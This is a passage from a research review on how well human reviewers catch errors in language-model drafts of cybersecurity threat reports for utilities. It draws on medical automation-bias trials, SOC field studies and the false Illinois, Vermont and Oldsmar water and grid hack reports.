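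On the hard tasks, the advantage became inconsistent. One question called for threat intelligence sharing, but several supported students chose automated response systems or deception technology. The group also tended to match redundancy (spare systems that keep a service running) with threats it does little to protect against. Pekaric and colleagues think some participants accepted fluent but unsuitable advice. This is plausible, but they don't report the models' output for each student, so they can't show that the wrong answers came from the models.

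Students with a model gave broader and better organised written answers. Seventy per cent of them mentioned staff training as a defence against phishing, compared with 27% of the unaided group. But some specific ideas came only from unaided students, such as placing the mail server in a separate network zone or logging in with a fingerprint. Reading a draft first can direct a reviewer's attention to what it contains, and may make them less likely to think of what is missing.

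Pekaric and colleagues also report that psychological resilience, the capacity to recover from stress, correlated very strongly with accuracy in the supported group (0.92, where 1 is a perfect match in rank order). That result should carry little weight because the group had only ten members, and most of their resilience scores lay within about a point of the average on a scale from 6 to 30. The whole study was exploratory, without random assignment, and none of its tasks involved a physical process. The study gives a plant some reason to expect that a model will help junior staff with common problems, and to be cautious about unusual ones.

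### Wrong advice in medicine

Researchers in medicine have run larger and better controlled experiments. Their evidence is indirect, since a physician judging a skin condition differs from an analyst judging a firewall rule. But in both cases someone with relevant training receives a fluent answer, sometimes with sources, and has to decide whether to trust it.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians each answer 16 multiple-choice questions on dermatology. For each question, the physician chose an answer unaided, then saw the model's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer. The model was a version of Llama 4, and its errors occurred naturally rather than being planted by the researchers.

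Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the model's answers, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The overall benefit was clear, but the physicians dealt poorly with the model's mistakes. The published counts imply that the model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions and that the physicians' final answers were right in only 31 of those (34%). They may have caught slightly more of the model's errors than this, because a physician could reject the model's wrong answer and keep a different wrong one.

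The same counts imply that the model was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored better by accepting every answer. A human check can reduce accuracy when the reviewer is worse than the model at answering the question. A control engineer reviewing a recommendation is in a stronger position than these physicians were, because the engineer has information about the plant that the model never received.

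The citations made the largest difference. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the model disagreed. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the cited passages supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one passage seemed to support it. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug and still not establish the answer.

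The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't vary the citations experimentally. Questions on which a wrong answer looked well supported may have been harder. The finding is still a warning about citation checks, which the port 502 draft would pass. Showing the passage next to the claim helps a reviewer who compares the two, but it may mislead one who only checks that the passage is there.

Other trials suggest that explanations don't solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on model-written second opinions, summarises several of them. In one randomised study, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased recommendations. The clinicians' accuracy fell, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. Training may not be enough either.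 Chanda and colleagues mention a study in which flawed suggestions from a language model reduced the accuracy of physicians who had been trained to use AI.

### When errors become rare

Most of these experiments contain far more errors than a SOC would tolerate. Half of the texts in the fabrication tests were false. A utility with a good model might see one wrong draft in fifty, and there is reason to think people check less carefully when errors are that rare. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, warn that more automation raises the risk that analysts stop looking for evidence that might contradict it. An influential 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey covered automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the review traced both complacency and automation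 bias to how people divide their attention. Someone with forty tasks and a tool that is nearly always right has good reason to focus on other tasks instead of checking the tool's output.

No experiment appears to have measured this effect on reviewers of threat reports, so the following figures are only an illustration. Suppose a new model cuts the share of wrong drafts from 20% to 2%, and the reviewer's catch rate drops from 70% to 40% because errors have become rare.

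| | Wrong drafts per 100 | Catch rate | Wrong drafts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 70% | 6.0 |
| New model, equally careful reviewer | 2 | 70% | 0.6 |
| New model, less careful reviewer | 2 | 40% | 1.2 |

The utility is still much better off with the new model. Even with no review, only two wrong drafts in 100 would pass, compared with six that passed review under the old model. But because the reviewer's attention has lapsed, twice as many errors get through as would if they had stayed as attentive as before. If the reviewer still wrongly rejects 5% of good drafts, they now stop about five good drafts and 0.8 bad ones in every 100, or about six good drafts for each bad one. Under the old model, they stopped four good drafts and 14 bad ones.

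A reviewer in this position gets very little practice at finding errors. A reviewer who reads ten drafts a day sees a wrong one about once a week. With a catch rate of 40%, the reviewer finds an error every two and a half weeks and learns of the others only if something breaks.

The catch rate can also fall even when reviewers are just as careful. In the worked case from the opening, 5 of the 20 wrong drafts contained errors about the plant that the SOC analyst could not detect. A better model will probably make fewer slips in the text and misread fewer advisories, but it won't make fewer errors about the plant unless somebody gives it the relevant information. If only those five drafts were still wrong, the analyst would catch none of them while working just as hard.

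*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a medical trial in which pathologists reviewed samples with a model that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. Only 12 observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. This offers some reassurance that expert reviewers don't necessarily follow a tool that is usually right, at least when they can see the original evidence. But people in a trial know that someone is measuring their work, and a trial doesn't reproduce the conditions of a night shift after many uneventful months.

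### Why a second reviewer helps less than expected

Two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors would together miss only 9% if they failed independently (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). Reviewers who read the same draft rarely do. Suppose that 20% of errors are in drafts so persuasive that both reviewers always accept them, and that each reviewer independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall, but together they miss about 21% (the full 20% plus about 1.25%).

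The rule behind this holds for any pair of equally good reviewers. Let *m* be a reviewer's chance of missing the error in a particular draft, which is high for some drafts and low for others. If the two reviewers' lapses are otherwise unrelated, then

share that both miss = (average of *m*)² + variance of *m*.

The first term is the 9% expected under independence. The second measures how much the drafts differ in difficulty and adds 12% in this example. Software engineers developed a theory of such coincident errors for programs that several teams write separately. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a medical paper on the overlap between clinicians' errors and those of language models, cites that theory.

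A second reviewer also adds false rejections. If either reviewer can stop a draft and each wrongly stops 5% of the good ones, together they will stop up to 9.75% of the good drafts. In the worked case of 100 drafts, they would stop eight good ones instead of four. In the persuasive-draft example, the second reviewer would cut the number of wrong drafts that pass from 6 to about 4, not to fewer than 2.

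The LANCE study is consistent with this concern. The two juniors and the model disagreed in fewer reports when the juniors could see the model's labels. Some of that agreement was probably justified, but to the extent that seeing the labels caused it, the second junior's approval is less informative than it looks.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Reviewers can keep their judgements independent by reaching their own conclusions before they see the draft. For the port 502 advisory, an analyst would first read the original and note the recommended action, "search the logs". The analyst would then notice at once that the draft advises blocking the port instead. The notes also help with omissions, since they may contain something the draft lacks.

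The unaided half of the LANCE study worked in much this way. The juniors labelled the reports alone, software compared their labels with the model's, and any report with a disagreement went to the senior analyst. The senior analyst received more reports than in the assisted half, but each disagreement reflected separate judgements. This procedure loses the 43% saving in time, which depends on showing people the model's answer. A utility could reserve it for drafts that propose a change to the control network.

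Reviewers who reach their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer can still be misled by it. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues had all committed to an answer, yet they abandoned 15 of 23 correct ones when the model's wrong answer seemed to have support. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone.

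Simply urging people to think again has a weak record. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* lists a 2014 controlled trial on diagnosis with the phrase "ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies" in its title. These strategies are habits of mind meant to interrupt a hasty conclusion.

The order of work also matters for the model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) raises the concern that a clinician's opinion, once typed into a model, can come back looking like the model's own analysis. If an analyst enters "probably the Iranian campaign" and the draft agrees, that agreement is not a second opinion. Analysts should keep their notes out of the model's input until the draft is finished.

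Another option is to plant known errors among the real drafts. This makes errors less rare, which should help keep reviewers alert if rarity is why their attention lapses, but none of the experiments above tested this. Planted errors are more certain to help with measurement, because a supervisor who knows which drafts are wrong can calculate a catch rate directly and avoid the circular scoring of the LANCE study.

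Measuring a reviewer's catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 48% and 85%. The supervisor needs around 80 planted errors to narrow that range to about ten points either way. At three per 100 drafts and ten drafts a day, that would take more than a year. A one-day exercise with many wrong drafts would be quicker, but it would measure how reviewers perform when they expect errors rather than on an ordinary day.

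The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If they are mostly mistyped ports, the catch rate will look excellent but won't measure how often reviewers catch advice that would cut off the pumps. Someone at a plant might also act on a draft that contains a planted error. The software should keep such drafts out of any system that can change a firewall, and tell the reviewer about the planted error as soon as they have decided.

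A second review by an engineer who knows the plant is the most logical remedy, though no experiment has tested it on threat reports. To keep the second judgement independent, the engineer should receive the recorded traffic and a question that cannot be answered from the draft, such as "What uses port 502 between the control room and the pumps?", rather than a polished draft that the analyst has already approved.

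The engineer's time is scarce, so a utility needs a rule for when to consult them. The LANCE study called in its expert only when somebody disagreed. That rule would fail in the port 502 case, where the analyst agrees with the model's output. A safer rule would depend on the proposed action, so that a change to the firewall in front of the pumps would go to the engineer even if everyone else confidently agreed on it.

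## Field and interview evidence: how analysts use and check model output

Researchers running an experiment choose the material and know which items are wrong, whereas analysts in a working SOC decide for themselves when to consult a model and how closely to read its answer, and they sign the result. Researchers have studied this through query logs, fieldwork and interviews, almost entirely in office settings. These studies show what analysts ask for, keep and change, but not how often the analysts are right.

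### What analysts ask for

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, which monitors its customers' networks for attacks, and had volunteered for the trial. Just over half did the initial sorting of alerts.

Raywood reports in *LLM Research Determines Usability in SOCs* that analysts sought a direct recommendation in only 4% of queries, which would be about 124 queries in ten months. The most common purposes were understanding or writing commands (31%) and writing or editing text (22%), according to a research survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). Martin Lochner, one of the study's researchers, said that analysts preferred evidence and context over an answer to "is this malicious?".

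Even with that preference, more than 4% of decisions may have depended on the model. For example, an analyst might ask what a command does, and the model might describe a command that switches off logging as routine maintenance. If the analyst closes the alert because of that answer, the log still records only a request for information.

The set-up also discouraged analysts from asking GPT-4 for a verdict. The model had no access to the internet or to eSentire's own systems, and company policy barred analysts from entering confidential data. Analysts presumably knew that GPT-4 could not reliably assess activity on a customer's network without data from it.

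A query log also can't show whether an analyst checked an answer. In the same survey, 41% of the analysts' interactions were one-off conversations. An analyst who asks one question and leaves may have believed the answer, dismissed it or tested it in another window, and the log looks the same in each case. Singh and colleagues classified the queries, used the model's replies only to work out what the analyst had meant, and didn't try to judge whether analysts checked the answers. CSIRO, the Australian science agency that ran the study with eSentire, plans to compare two years of logs with analysts' own accounts, which may show how often the analysts thought they were checking.

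### What happens to a draft

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in the SOC of a large American university. Two doctoral students worked there as analysts and built a language-model assistant, the Companion, which they offered to experienced colleagues for the last four months. The study gives a closer view because the researchers could compare each draft with the report the analyst filed.

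An analyst gives the Companion a ticket, the record of one alert that someone must investigate and close. The model looks up the reputation of any outside address and identifies the internal machine that contacted it and that machine's owner. It then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It can read the SOC's data but can't change anything, and it runs on the university's own hardware.

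The researchers compared drafts and final reports for 108 tickets from late April to the end of July 2026. Six analysts used the tool, but three of them handled 100 of the tickets.

| Part of the draft | Tickets on which the analyst kept it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text, whole or in part | 98 | 91% |
| Verdict | 72 | 67% |
| Recommended action | 74 | 69% |

Analysts rarely reworked the text. On 59 tickets, at least 95% of the draft matched the final report, and on most of the others the analyst either changed little or wrote something largely new. On 91 tickets, the analyst sent the model nothing after the first request.

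The analysts did judge the recommendation separately from the rest of the draft. On almost a third of tickets, the analyst deleted the recommended action and filed a report that called for none, but kept nearly as much of the draft as other analysts did. This is encouraging for a verification gate because the port 502 draft needs the same edit, although the university's analysts were judging a network they knew.

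### Which way the corrections went

The published counts make it possible to work out how each verdict changed between draft and final report.

| Verdict in the draft | Filed as benign | Filed as uncertain | Filed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Nearly all the analysts' changes made the model's verdict milder, and many were probably right. Of the 26 uncertain verdicts that analysts filed as benign, 15 concerned the same alarm, about a service that lets people reach a computer from outside through another company's network. The analysts knew that students often set up such connections, but the model didn't have that information. The same alarm about a computer in a waterworks' control room would deserve a very different response, so an analyst who moved from the university to a waterworks would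 have to relearn what is normal.

Banstola and colleagues looked at the reasons in all seven cases where the analyst changed a "malicious" verdict to "benign". They found one clear error by the model. The alert had included a link to a page about a piece of malware as background, and the draft reported that malware as if it had been found on the machine. The other six were matters of judgement, and in four of those the firewall had already blocked the traffic.

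The 38 benign verdicts are more worrying because any missed attack would be among them, and no analyst changed any of them. They may all have been correct, since most alerts in any SOC are harmless, but nobody re-examined them. Even if an independent analyst had checked all 38 and found no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 8%. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that their analysts had read the model's reasoning and so weren't independent judges of its accuracy. They suggest paying outside analysts to redo some of the tickets.

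Analysts also never added an action that the model hadn't recommended. In the water utility's case, analysts with the same habits might remove the bad advice to block port 502, but they wouldn't add the third pumping station that the draft left out.

The researchers recorded one invented indicator, a web domain that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. It fitted the pattern the alert was about, so nothing in the draft made it look odd. The analyst found it by asking where it had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but it is only one catch by one analyst, and a catch rate can't be calculated without an independent check of the other drafts.

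### Screenshots and personal instructions

Analysts ran only three tickets through the Companion in its first four weeks, and one analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand. The early drafts reported search results as text, which the model could have made up. The researchers then had the Companion take a screenshot of each page it consulted and attach it to the draft. Use then rose sharply, and over the last four weeks analysts ran almost half of the SOC's tickets through it. They kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the later reports.

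A screenshot is good evidence that a search returned a certain result, because this model could produce only text. But the screenshot doesn't show that the result is relevant to the case. When the Companion presented background information as a finding, it had looked up the malware's hash, so a genuine page about the malware could have accompanied a false claim about the machine.

Analysts could also rewrite the model's standing instructions, including the order of its searches and the layout of its reports. Drafts written under an analyst's own instructions had a median overlap of 98% with the final report, compared with 70% under the original instructions. Banstola and colleagues link this to growing trust, but it may also be because a report already in the analyst's preferred layout needs less editing, whether or not it is correct. Personal instructions may also pass on the analyst's blind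 spots. If an analyst never thinks to check remote pumping stations, a model that follows the analyst's routine won't check them either, and the draft will look complete to the person reviewing it.

One analyst said towards the end, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The tool was still voluntary and unofficial, and managers had limited it to people with at least six months in the SOC so that errors were less likely to be missed. A utility that made such a tool compulsory for everyone, including new staff on night shifts, couldn't assume that they would check its output as carefully.

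### Errors that reveal themselves

In a second study, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) spent six months in the SOC of a multinational company, working with 18 of its security staff. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* describes several tools they built there, including one that writes searches for the company's logs. The first version couldn't take in the details of an alert, so it filled its searches with generic or invented values, and analysts found that it disrupted their work. After the researchers added a separate box for log data and the SOC director told analysts to contribute examples from their own work, people began to use the tool more often.

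The analysts' complaints show that they notice some invented values, but invented values are easy to notice in a search. A search for a machine that doesn't exist returns nothing, and an analyst who knows the network will wonder why. An invented address in a threat report produces no such clue until somebody acts on it. Even an empty search result can mislead, because an analyst may take it to mean that there is no threat.

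Another of the tools was meant to find machines that had stopped reporting to the security system. The company's AI governance team hadn't approved letting the model fetch data from other internal systems, so analysts had to supply it by hand. A plant is likely to impose similar limits, with good reason. The reviewer then has to know what data the model lacked as well as what it wrote.

### What practitioners hand over

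For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had used language models, from 17 organisations, between January 2025 and April 2026. They were seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers and three red teamers, who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. Participants named 15 uses for language models, from writing detection rules to training new staff, and rated each for impact and feasibility.

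Participants were most comfortable using models for language tasks. Almost all of them found models helpful for summarising threat intelligence, and they rated incident reports highly on both scales. One engineer's SOC was testing model-written reports at the time of the interview but was unsure whether customers would accept the quality. The engineer later told the researchers that the tool was in regular use.

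Most participants rejected models for core security decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," one red teamer said. A manager described a model that kept reporting the company's nightly backups as possible data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look like theft and the model had no information about the backup schedule. Missing local context also causes the error in the port 502 draft.

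Online discussions follow a similar pattern. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts from December 2022 to September 2025. Posters talked most about using models to respond to incidents and sort alerts, but when they described what they had adopted, they focused more on lower-risk tasks that they controlled and could check easily. They rarely let a model act alone, and many complained about the effort of verifying its output. The study counted posts rather than people, and 863 of the posts came from a single forum. The researchers couldn't confirm the posters' jobs, and they note that Reddit users tend to be keener on new technology than their colleagues.

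Safe language tasks and risky decisions are less clearly divided than practitioners suggest. A threat intelligence summary determines which advisories anyone reads in full and which facts reach the decision-maker. When Mezzi and colleagues tested models on long reports, more than a quarter of the vulnerabilities the models extracted were wrong. If a summary misidentifies the affected controller as one the utility doesn't own, nobody at the utility will decide whether to act on the advisory.

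Some participants were also willing to let software act on alerts. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the response when an account appears to log in from two distant places at once. One analyst argued that a slow response is riskier than a wrong one, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. That is reasonable for an office account, but a water utility can't wait until the next day to reconnect its control room to the pumps.

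### The fear of missed attacks

Although SOC staff have long complained about false alarms, the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed worried more about missed attacks. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." When asked to rate five risks of language models, almost all the interviewees rated over-reliance highest, mainly because an analyst who trusts a model may let a real attack through.

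Participants blamed people more than models. They said that inexperienced analysts trust a model's suggestions more readily than senior analysts do, and that tired or hurried analysts use them as a shortcut. Some thought that sharing a decision with a machine makes people feel less responsible for it. A few admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. One manager predicted that once the tool works well, somebody will skip the review because that is easier, and skipping it will eventually become normal.

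Most participants wanted models to raise false alarms rather than miss threats, and to leave people to sort them out. The university fieldwork suggests a drawback to this approach. The Companion labelled 70 of its 108 tickets uncertain or malicious, and analysts filed 33 of those as benign. People who dismiss nearly half of a tool's warnings, usually for good reason, may become quicker to dismiss the next one. In a plant, each extra warning about the control network could also take up the time of an engineer who may be the only one there able to judge it.

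### Safeguards in words and in practice

The participants proposed many safeguards but had put far fewer into practice.

| Safeguard | What participants said | What they reported doing |
|---|---|---|
| Human check | Most wanted a person to verify output before it takes effect | One described experienced colleagues cross-checking by hand; a few admitted to not always checking |
| Giving the model relevant internal documents through automatic search | Proposed in almost all interviews | One participant used it |
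| Training a model on the SOC's own data | Widely proposed | None had done it; they lacked the data, resources or expertise |
| Running the model on private hardware | Almost all said that it would largely prevent data leaks | 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud models in their SOC |
| Rules on what staff may enter | Most favoured clear policies | One manager said that staff had emailed data to private accounts to use ChatGPT |

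Many participants also wanted models to give reasons and sources. Two had doubts, one because the sources aren't always reliable and the other because a model can produce a convincing argument for a wrong answer. The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues supports the second doubt, since physicians abandoned correct answers more often when the model's wrong answer seemed supported.

Another proposal was to have two people approve each response plan before anyone uses it. Their expertise would matter, since some participants said only experts can reliably spot a model's errors. Others valued models mainly for helping junior staff. If both are right, the people who gain most from a draft are the least able to check it.

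### Stated caution and measured accuracy

The logs, interviews and Reddit posts suggest that analysts prefer to make decisions themselves. At eSentire, analysts chose what to ask and rarely requested a verdict. But the Companion put a verdict and a recommendation in every draft, whether or not the analyst wanted them, and analysts kept about two thirds of each. The tool's design therefore strongly influences whether analysts see the model's conclusion before reaching their own. A utility that wants independent judgement could hide the model's verdict until the analyst has recorded their own.

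Analysts also say they want to see how a model reached its answer. One of the Companion's main users said so when asked what would increase their trust. Yet the researchers recorded a request for an explanation on only one of the 108 tickets and a demand for raw evidence on six. The tool displayed every step of its work, so analysts may have read the steps instead of asking, but Banstola and colleagues do not report how often they did.

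None of this evidence gives a catch rate, because no study here had an answer key. Thurner and colleagues warn that participants may have overstated how thoroughly they check. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, an earlier paper by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues about the corporate SOC, cites research showing that people report some security habits reliably but are less reliable about complex tasks within a larger workflow. Checking a threat report is such a task. An analyst can honestly report reading every draft carefully and still miss important errors, as experienced reviewers did in the experiments with fabricated texts.

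### What responders need at an industrial site

Asiri and colleagues surveyed ICS professionals about indicators and automated detection in general, not about language-model drafts. The surveys are still useful here because they covered what people need to judge an indicator in a plant. A first group of 32 rated indicators and data sources, and a second group of 20 answered questions about people and organisations.

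The indicators that participants found useful depended on the attack. For attacks like Stuxnet, the malware found in 2010 that sabotaged industrial controllers, they looked for unusual outbound traffic and changes to the controllers' programs. For attacks like those on Ukraine's power grid, they valued signs that remote-access connections were being misused. When an attacker was intercepting and altering messages between devices, inconsistent message contents were an important sign. A reviewer therefore needs to know what kind of attack a draft describes to judge whether its indicators make sense, even if every address it lists is correct.

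All 32 participants in the first survey rated network traffic as highly important. Data from field devices such as sensors and controllers could also be valuable, but it is hard to collect and may soon disappear. This favours showing reviewers recorded traffic first.

Of the 20 participants in the second group, 95% wanted a human in the loop, but only 60% considered human analysts better than automated systems at detecting anomalies. At least seven participants therefore wanted a person involved without rating people as the better detectors. Their reasons may have been responsibility, knowledge of the plant, or caution.

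Asiri and colleagues also cite industry surveys by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which the share of respondents who rated the threat to ICS as high rose from 38% in 2019 to 44% in 2023. Those figures measure concern about the threat, but not who reads threat reports at a plant or whether that person has time to check them.

Participants named obstacles that would affect any verification gate. Industrial components often log too little, legal and company rules restrict what people can share, and frequent alerts make staff less attentive. Participants also described poor communication between security teams and the people who run production, which could undermine a rule that sends every change on the inner firewall to a control engineer. An analyst who has never spoken to the engineers may not know whom to ask about port 502, and an engineer who gets an unexplained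 question from an unfamiliar team may leave it until the next day.

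## Case evidence: false or misread reports about industrial sites

Three well-known reports of attacks on American utilities show when asking the plant is enough to verify a report and when it isn't. In Illinois in 2011, nobody phoned the one man who could explain the evidence. In Vermont in 2016, the utility itself overstated what it had found. In Oldsmar, Florida, in 2021, the city confirmed an attack that its former manager now says never happened. People, not language models, wrote these reports, so the cases show what a verification gate has to check but not how often models err.

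### A burnt-out pump in Illinois

On 8 November 2011, an employee of the Curran-Gardner water district, near Springfield, called in a computer repairman while investigating a failed pump. The repairman checked the control system's logs and found a connection made in June from a Russian IP address. According to *Comedy of Errors Led to False ‘Water-Pump Hack’ Report* (Zetter, 2011), the district told the Environmental Protection Agency as a precaution. The information then reached the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center, where state police and federal agencies share information.

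On 10 November the centre sent out a report titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". It claimed that an intruder in Russia had switched the control system on and off until the pump burned out, and assumed that the intruder had stolen a contractor's password. Joe Weiss, a control-system security specialist, obtained the report, blogged about it and gave details to reporters. That one report led to dozens of news stories.

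The login was genuine and harmless. Jim Mimlitz, whose company had helped set up the control system, was on holiday in Russia that June when somebody at the district phoned to ask him to look at some data charts. He logged in under his own name, changed nothing and didn't mention where he was. His username appeared in the log next to the Russian IP address, but none of the report's writers called him. He told Zetter that one phone call would have cleared it up.

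ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency response team for industrial control systems, heard about the report on 16 November. According to its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), the team first obtained a log file and found nothing in it to support the claim. Because this didn't rule out an intrusion, ICS-CERT sent people to the site to interview staff, inspect the equipment and collect more records. On 22 November the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced that it and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion, in a statement reproduced in Nextgov's *DHS Finds No Evidence Hackers Penetrated Illinois Water Plant* (2011). The correction came 12 days after the centre's report and six days after ICS-CERT learned of it. Mimlitz's explanation of the Russian address appeared on 30 November. He also said the logs indicated an electrical or mechanical fault in the pump, although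 ICS-CERT was still investigating the cause when it published its bulletin.

A DHS official told Zetter that six offices would have had to approve the report if DHS had issued it. The state centre issued it instead, so none of them approved it. Their approval might not have helped much, because officials reading the same text would have known no more about the contractor's holiday than its writers did.

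### A matching address in Vermont

On 29 December 2016, DHS and the FBI published a list of indicators linked to a Russian hacking campaign they called Grizzly Steppe. Burlington Electric Department, a city-owned utility, loaded the list into its scanning system. When an employee checked his Yahoo email the next morning, the system flagged a connection to one of the listed IP addresses. The utility's general manager told Hackett (2017), in *Hear the ‘Hacked’ Vermont Utility Manager In His Own Words*, that staff took the laptop off the network and told the federal authorities.

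At that point, the utility knew only that one laptop had contacted one address on a list. But unnamed officials told the Washington Post that code associated with the Russian hackers had turned up inside a Vermont utility. That evening the newspaper reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the electricity grid, and The Press Democrat reprinted the story as *Russian hackers penetrated US electricity grid through a utility in Vermont*.

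The utility knew the claim about the grid was false because the laptop was on its business network, which is separate from the grid controls. WNPR (2016) had published a statement to that effect by 10:06 that night, and the Post corrected its story, so the claim lasted only hours. The Post later said it had tried to contact both of Vermont's main utilities, but WNPR found no mention of this in the first archived version of the story.

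The utility's statement was also inaccurate. Burlington Electric Department (2016) announced that it had "detected the malware", but its scanner had detected only a connection. Over the weekend, the utility changed the wording to "suspicious Internet traffic".

The supposed Russian link took several days to discredit. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Vermont utility apparently not a target of Russian hacking*, a reprint of the Post's follow-up, reports that federal officials had seen traffic with the same address elsewhere in the country and thought it might be harmless. The alert had still led the utility to a laptop that deserved attention, because officials found that it contained Neutrino, a set of tools that criminals use to deliver malware. Neutrino had no apparent connection with Grizzly Steppe.

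DHS and the FBI had warned that some traffic from the listed addresses might be legitimate. At least 30% of the addresses belonged to widely used services, such as public proxies and servers run by Amazon and Yahoo. Robert Lee, chief executive of Dragos, thought the report had no technical value for defenders. A senior DHS official replied that Russian hackers deliberately hide in ordinary traffic, so defenders should search their logs for it. Taken together, these arguments support using a match with the list to start a search more than using it to name the attacker. Blocking the whole list at a firewall could have cut staff off from ordinary websites.

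### Doubts about the Oldsmar attack

In February 2021 Bob Gualtieri, the sheriff of Pinellas County, announced that an intruder had broken into the computer system at Oldsmar's water treatment plant. Good Morning America reported that investigators believed the intruder had used remote access software to raise the level of sodium hydroxide, or lye, from about 100 parts per million to 11,100. An operator saw the change and reversed it within minutes. The city told the sheriff's office, which told the FBI and the Secret Service, according to ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021). Federal agencies then warned other water plants. In a speech quoted by ProPublica, the mayor told the city council on 16 February, "We were breached, there's no question."

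Two years later Al Braithwaite, who had been city manager at the time, gave a different account at a conference. According to Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023), he called the incident a "non-event" that was over in two minutes and said an employee had clicked the wrong buttons. He added that a four-month FBI investigation had reached the same conclusion.

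It is less clear whether the FBI publicly agrees. ABC Action News' *FBI and former city manager say Oldsmar cyberattack never happened* attributes the employee-error explanation to both. But according to Water Online (2023), the FBI's Tampa office declined to comment on the investigation after Braithwaite spoke. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* concludes only "maybe not". An employee's mistake now looks more likely than it did in 2021, but much of the public case for it depends on the word of Braithwaite, who had himself promised upgrades in 2021 to prevent another such incident.

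The doubts became public about 25 months after the sheriff's announcement. If Braithwaite is right and the FBI started investigating at once, it reached its conclusion by about June 2021, and other water plants kept treating Oldsmar as a proven attack for nearly two more years.

The operator was right to lower the dose, whoever had raised it. City officials said that acidity alarms would have caught the change if he hadn't, and KPBS (2021) reported that the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers. The advice to secure remote access was also sound, whether or not an intruder had used it that day. A reviewer can therefore approve a recommendation and still mark the account of the incident as unconfirmed.

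### What two reviewers could have settled

In this hypothetical comparison, another utility's SOC receives each claim soon after it comes out. One reviewer has only the published text, while the other can also phone the site. The last column is partly inference, especially for Oldsmar, where the records are not public.

| Claim | Reviewer with only the text | Reviewer who can call the site | Who or what would settle it |
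|---|---|---|---|
| Russian hackers destroyed a pump (Illinois) | Can ask how a login in June broke a pump in November, but can't rule out a stolen password | Can learn that the account belongs to a contractor, but the district didn't know he had been in Russia | The contractor; logs from the control system; inspection of the pump |
| Hackers penetrated the grid (Burlington) | Can't tell which network the laptop was on | Gets the answer in one call | The utility's own staff |
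| Russian malware was on the laptop (Burlington) | Can find the warning about legitimate traffic in the government's report | On the first day, hears that the utility had "detected the malware" | The owner of the address; examination of the laptop |
| An intruder changed the lye level (Oldsmar) | Can note that investigators had no suspect and no known origin | In February 2021, hears the city confirm it | Remote access records, compared with the operator's account |

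One call to the site would have settled only one of the four claims. For two others, it might have made the reviewer more confident of something false or doubtful. The Vermont utility knew which network its laptop was on, but it had only inferred the malware from a match with the government's list. A call gives the reviewer no new evidence when the person answering is repeating an inference.

The wording of the question matters, because a general one such as "Were you hacked?" invites an opinion. Asking whose account was used and where its owner was in June would have led the Illinois investigators to Mimlitz, even though nobody at the district could have said where he was. At Oldsmar, the useful question would have been whether the command came through a remote session or from the plant's own keyboard. A plant can answer that afterward only if it records the two separately.

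A reviewer who has only the text can still separate observations from conclusions. In Illinois, the observations were a login and, five months later, a broken pump. The conclusions were that someone had stolen the password and used it to damage the pump. ICS-CERT and the FBI later described the centre's findings as "initial raw reporting and not conclusive in nature", according to Dark Reading's *DHS, FBI Dispute Illinois Water Hack*. Weiss complained to Zetter that the report had gone out without any warning that it was preliminary. With such a warning, a SOC could have searched its own logs for foreign logins and left its firewalls unchanged.

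The Illinois error was in the centre's report itself, so a model's faithful summary of that report would have passed both a comparison with it and a citation check.

### The evidence that industrial reports leave out

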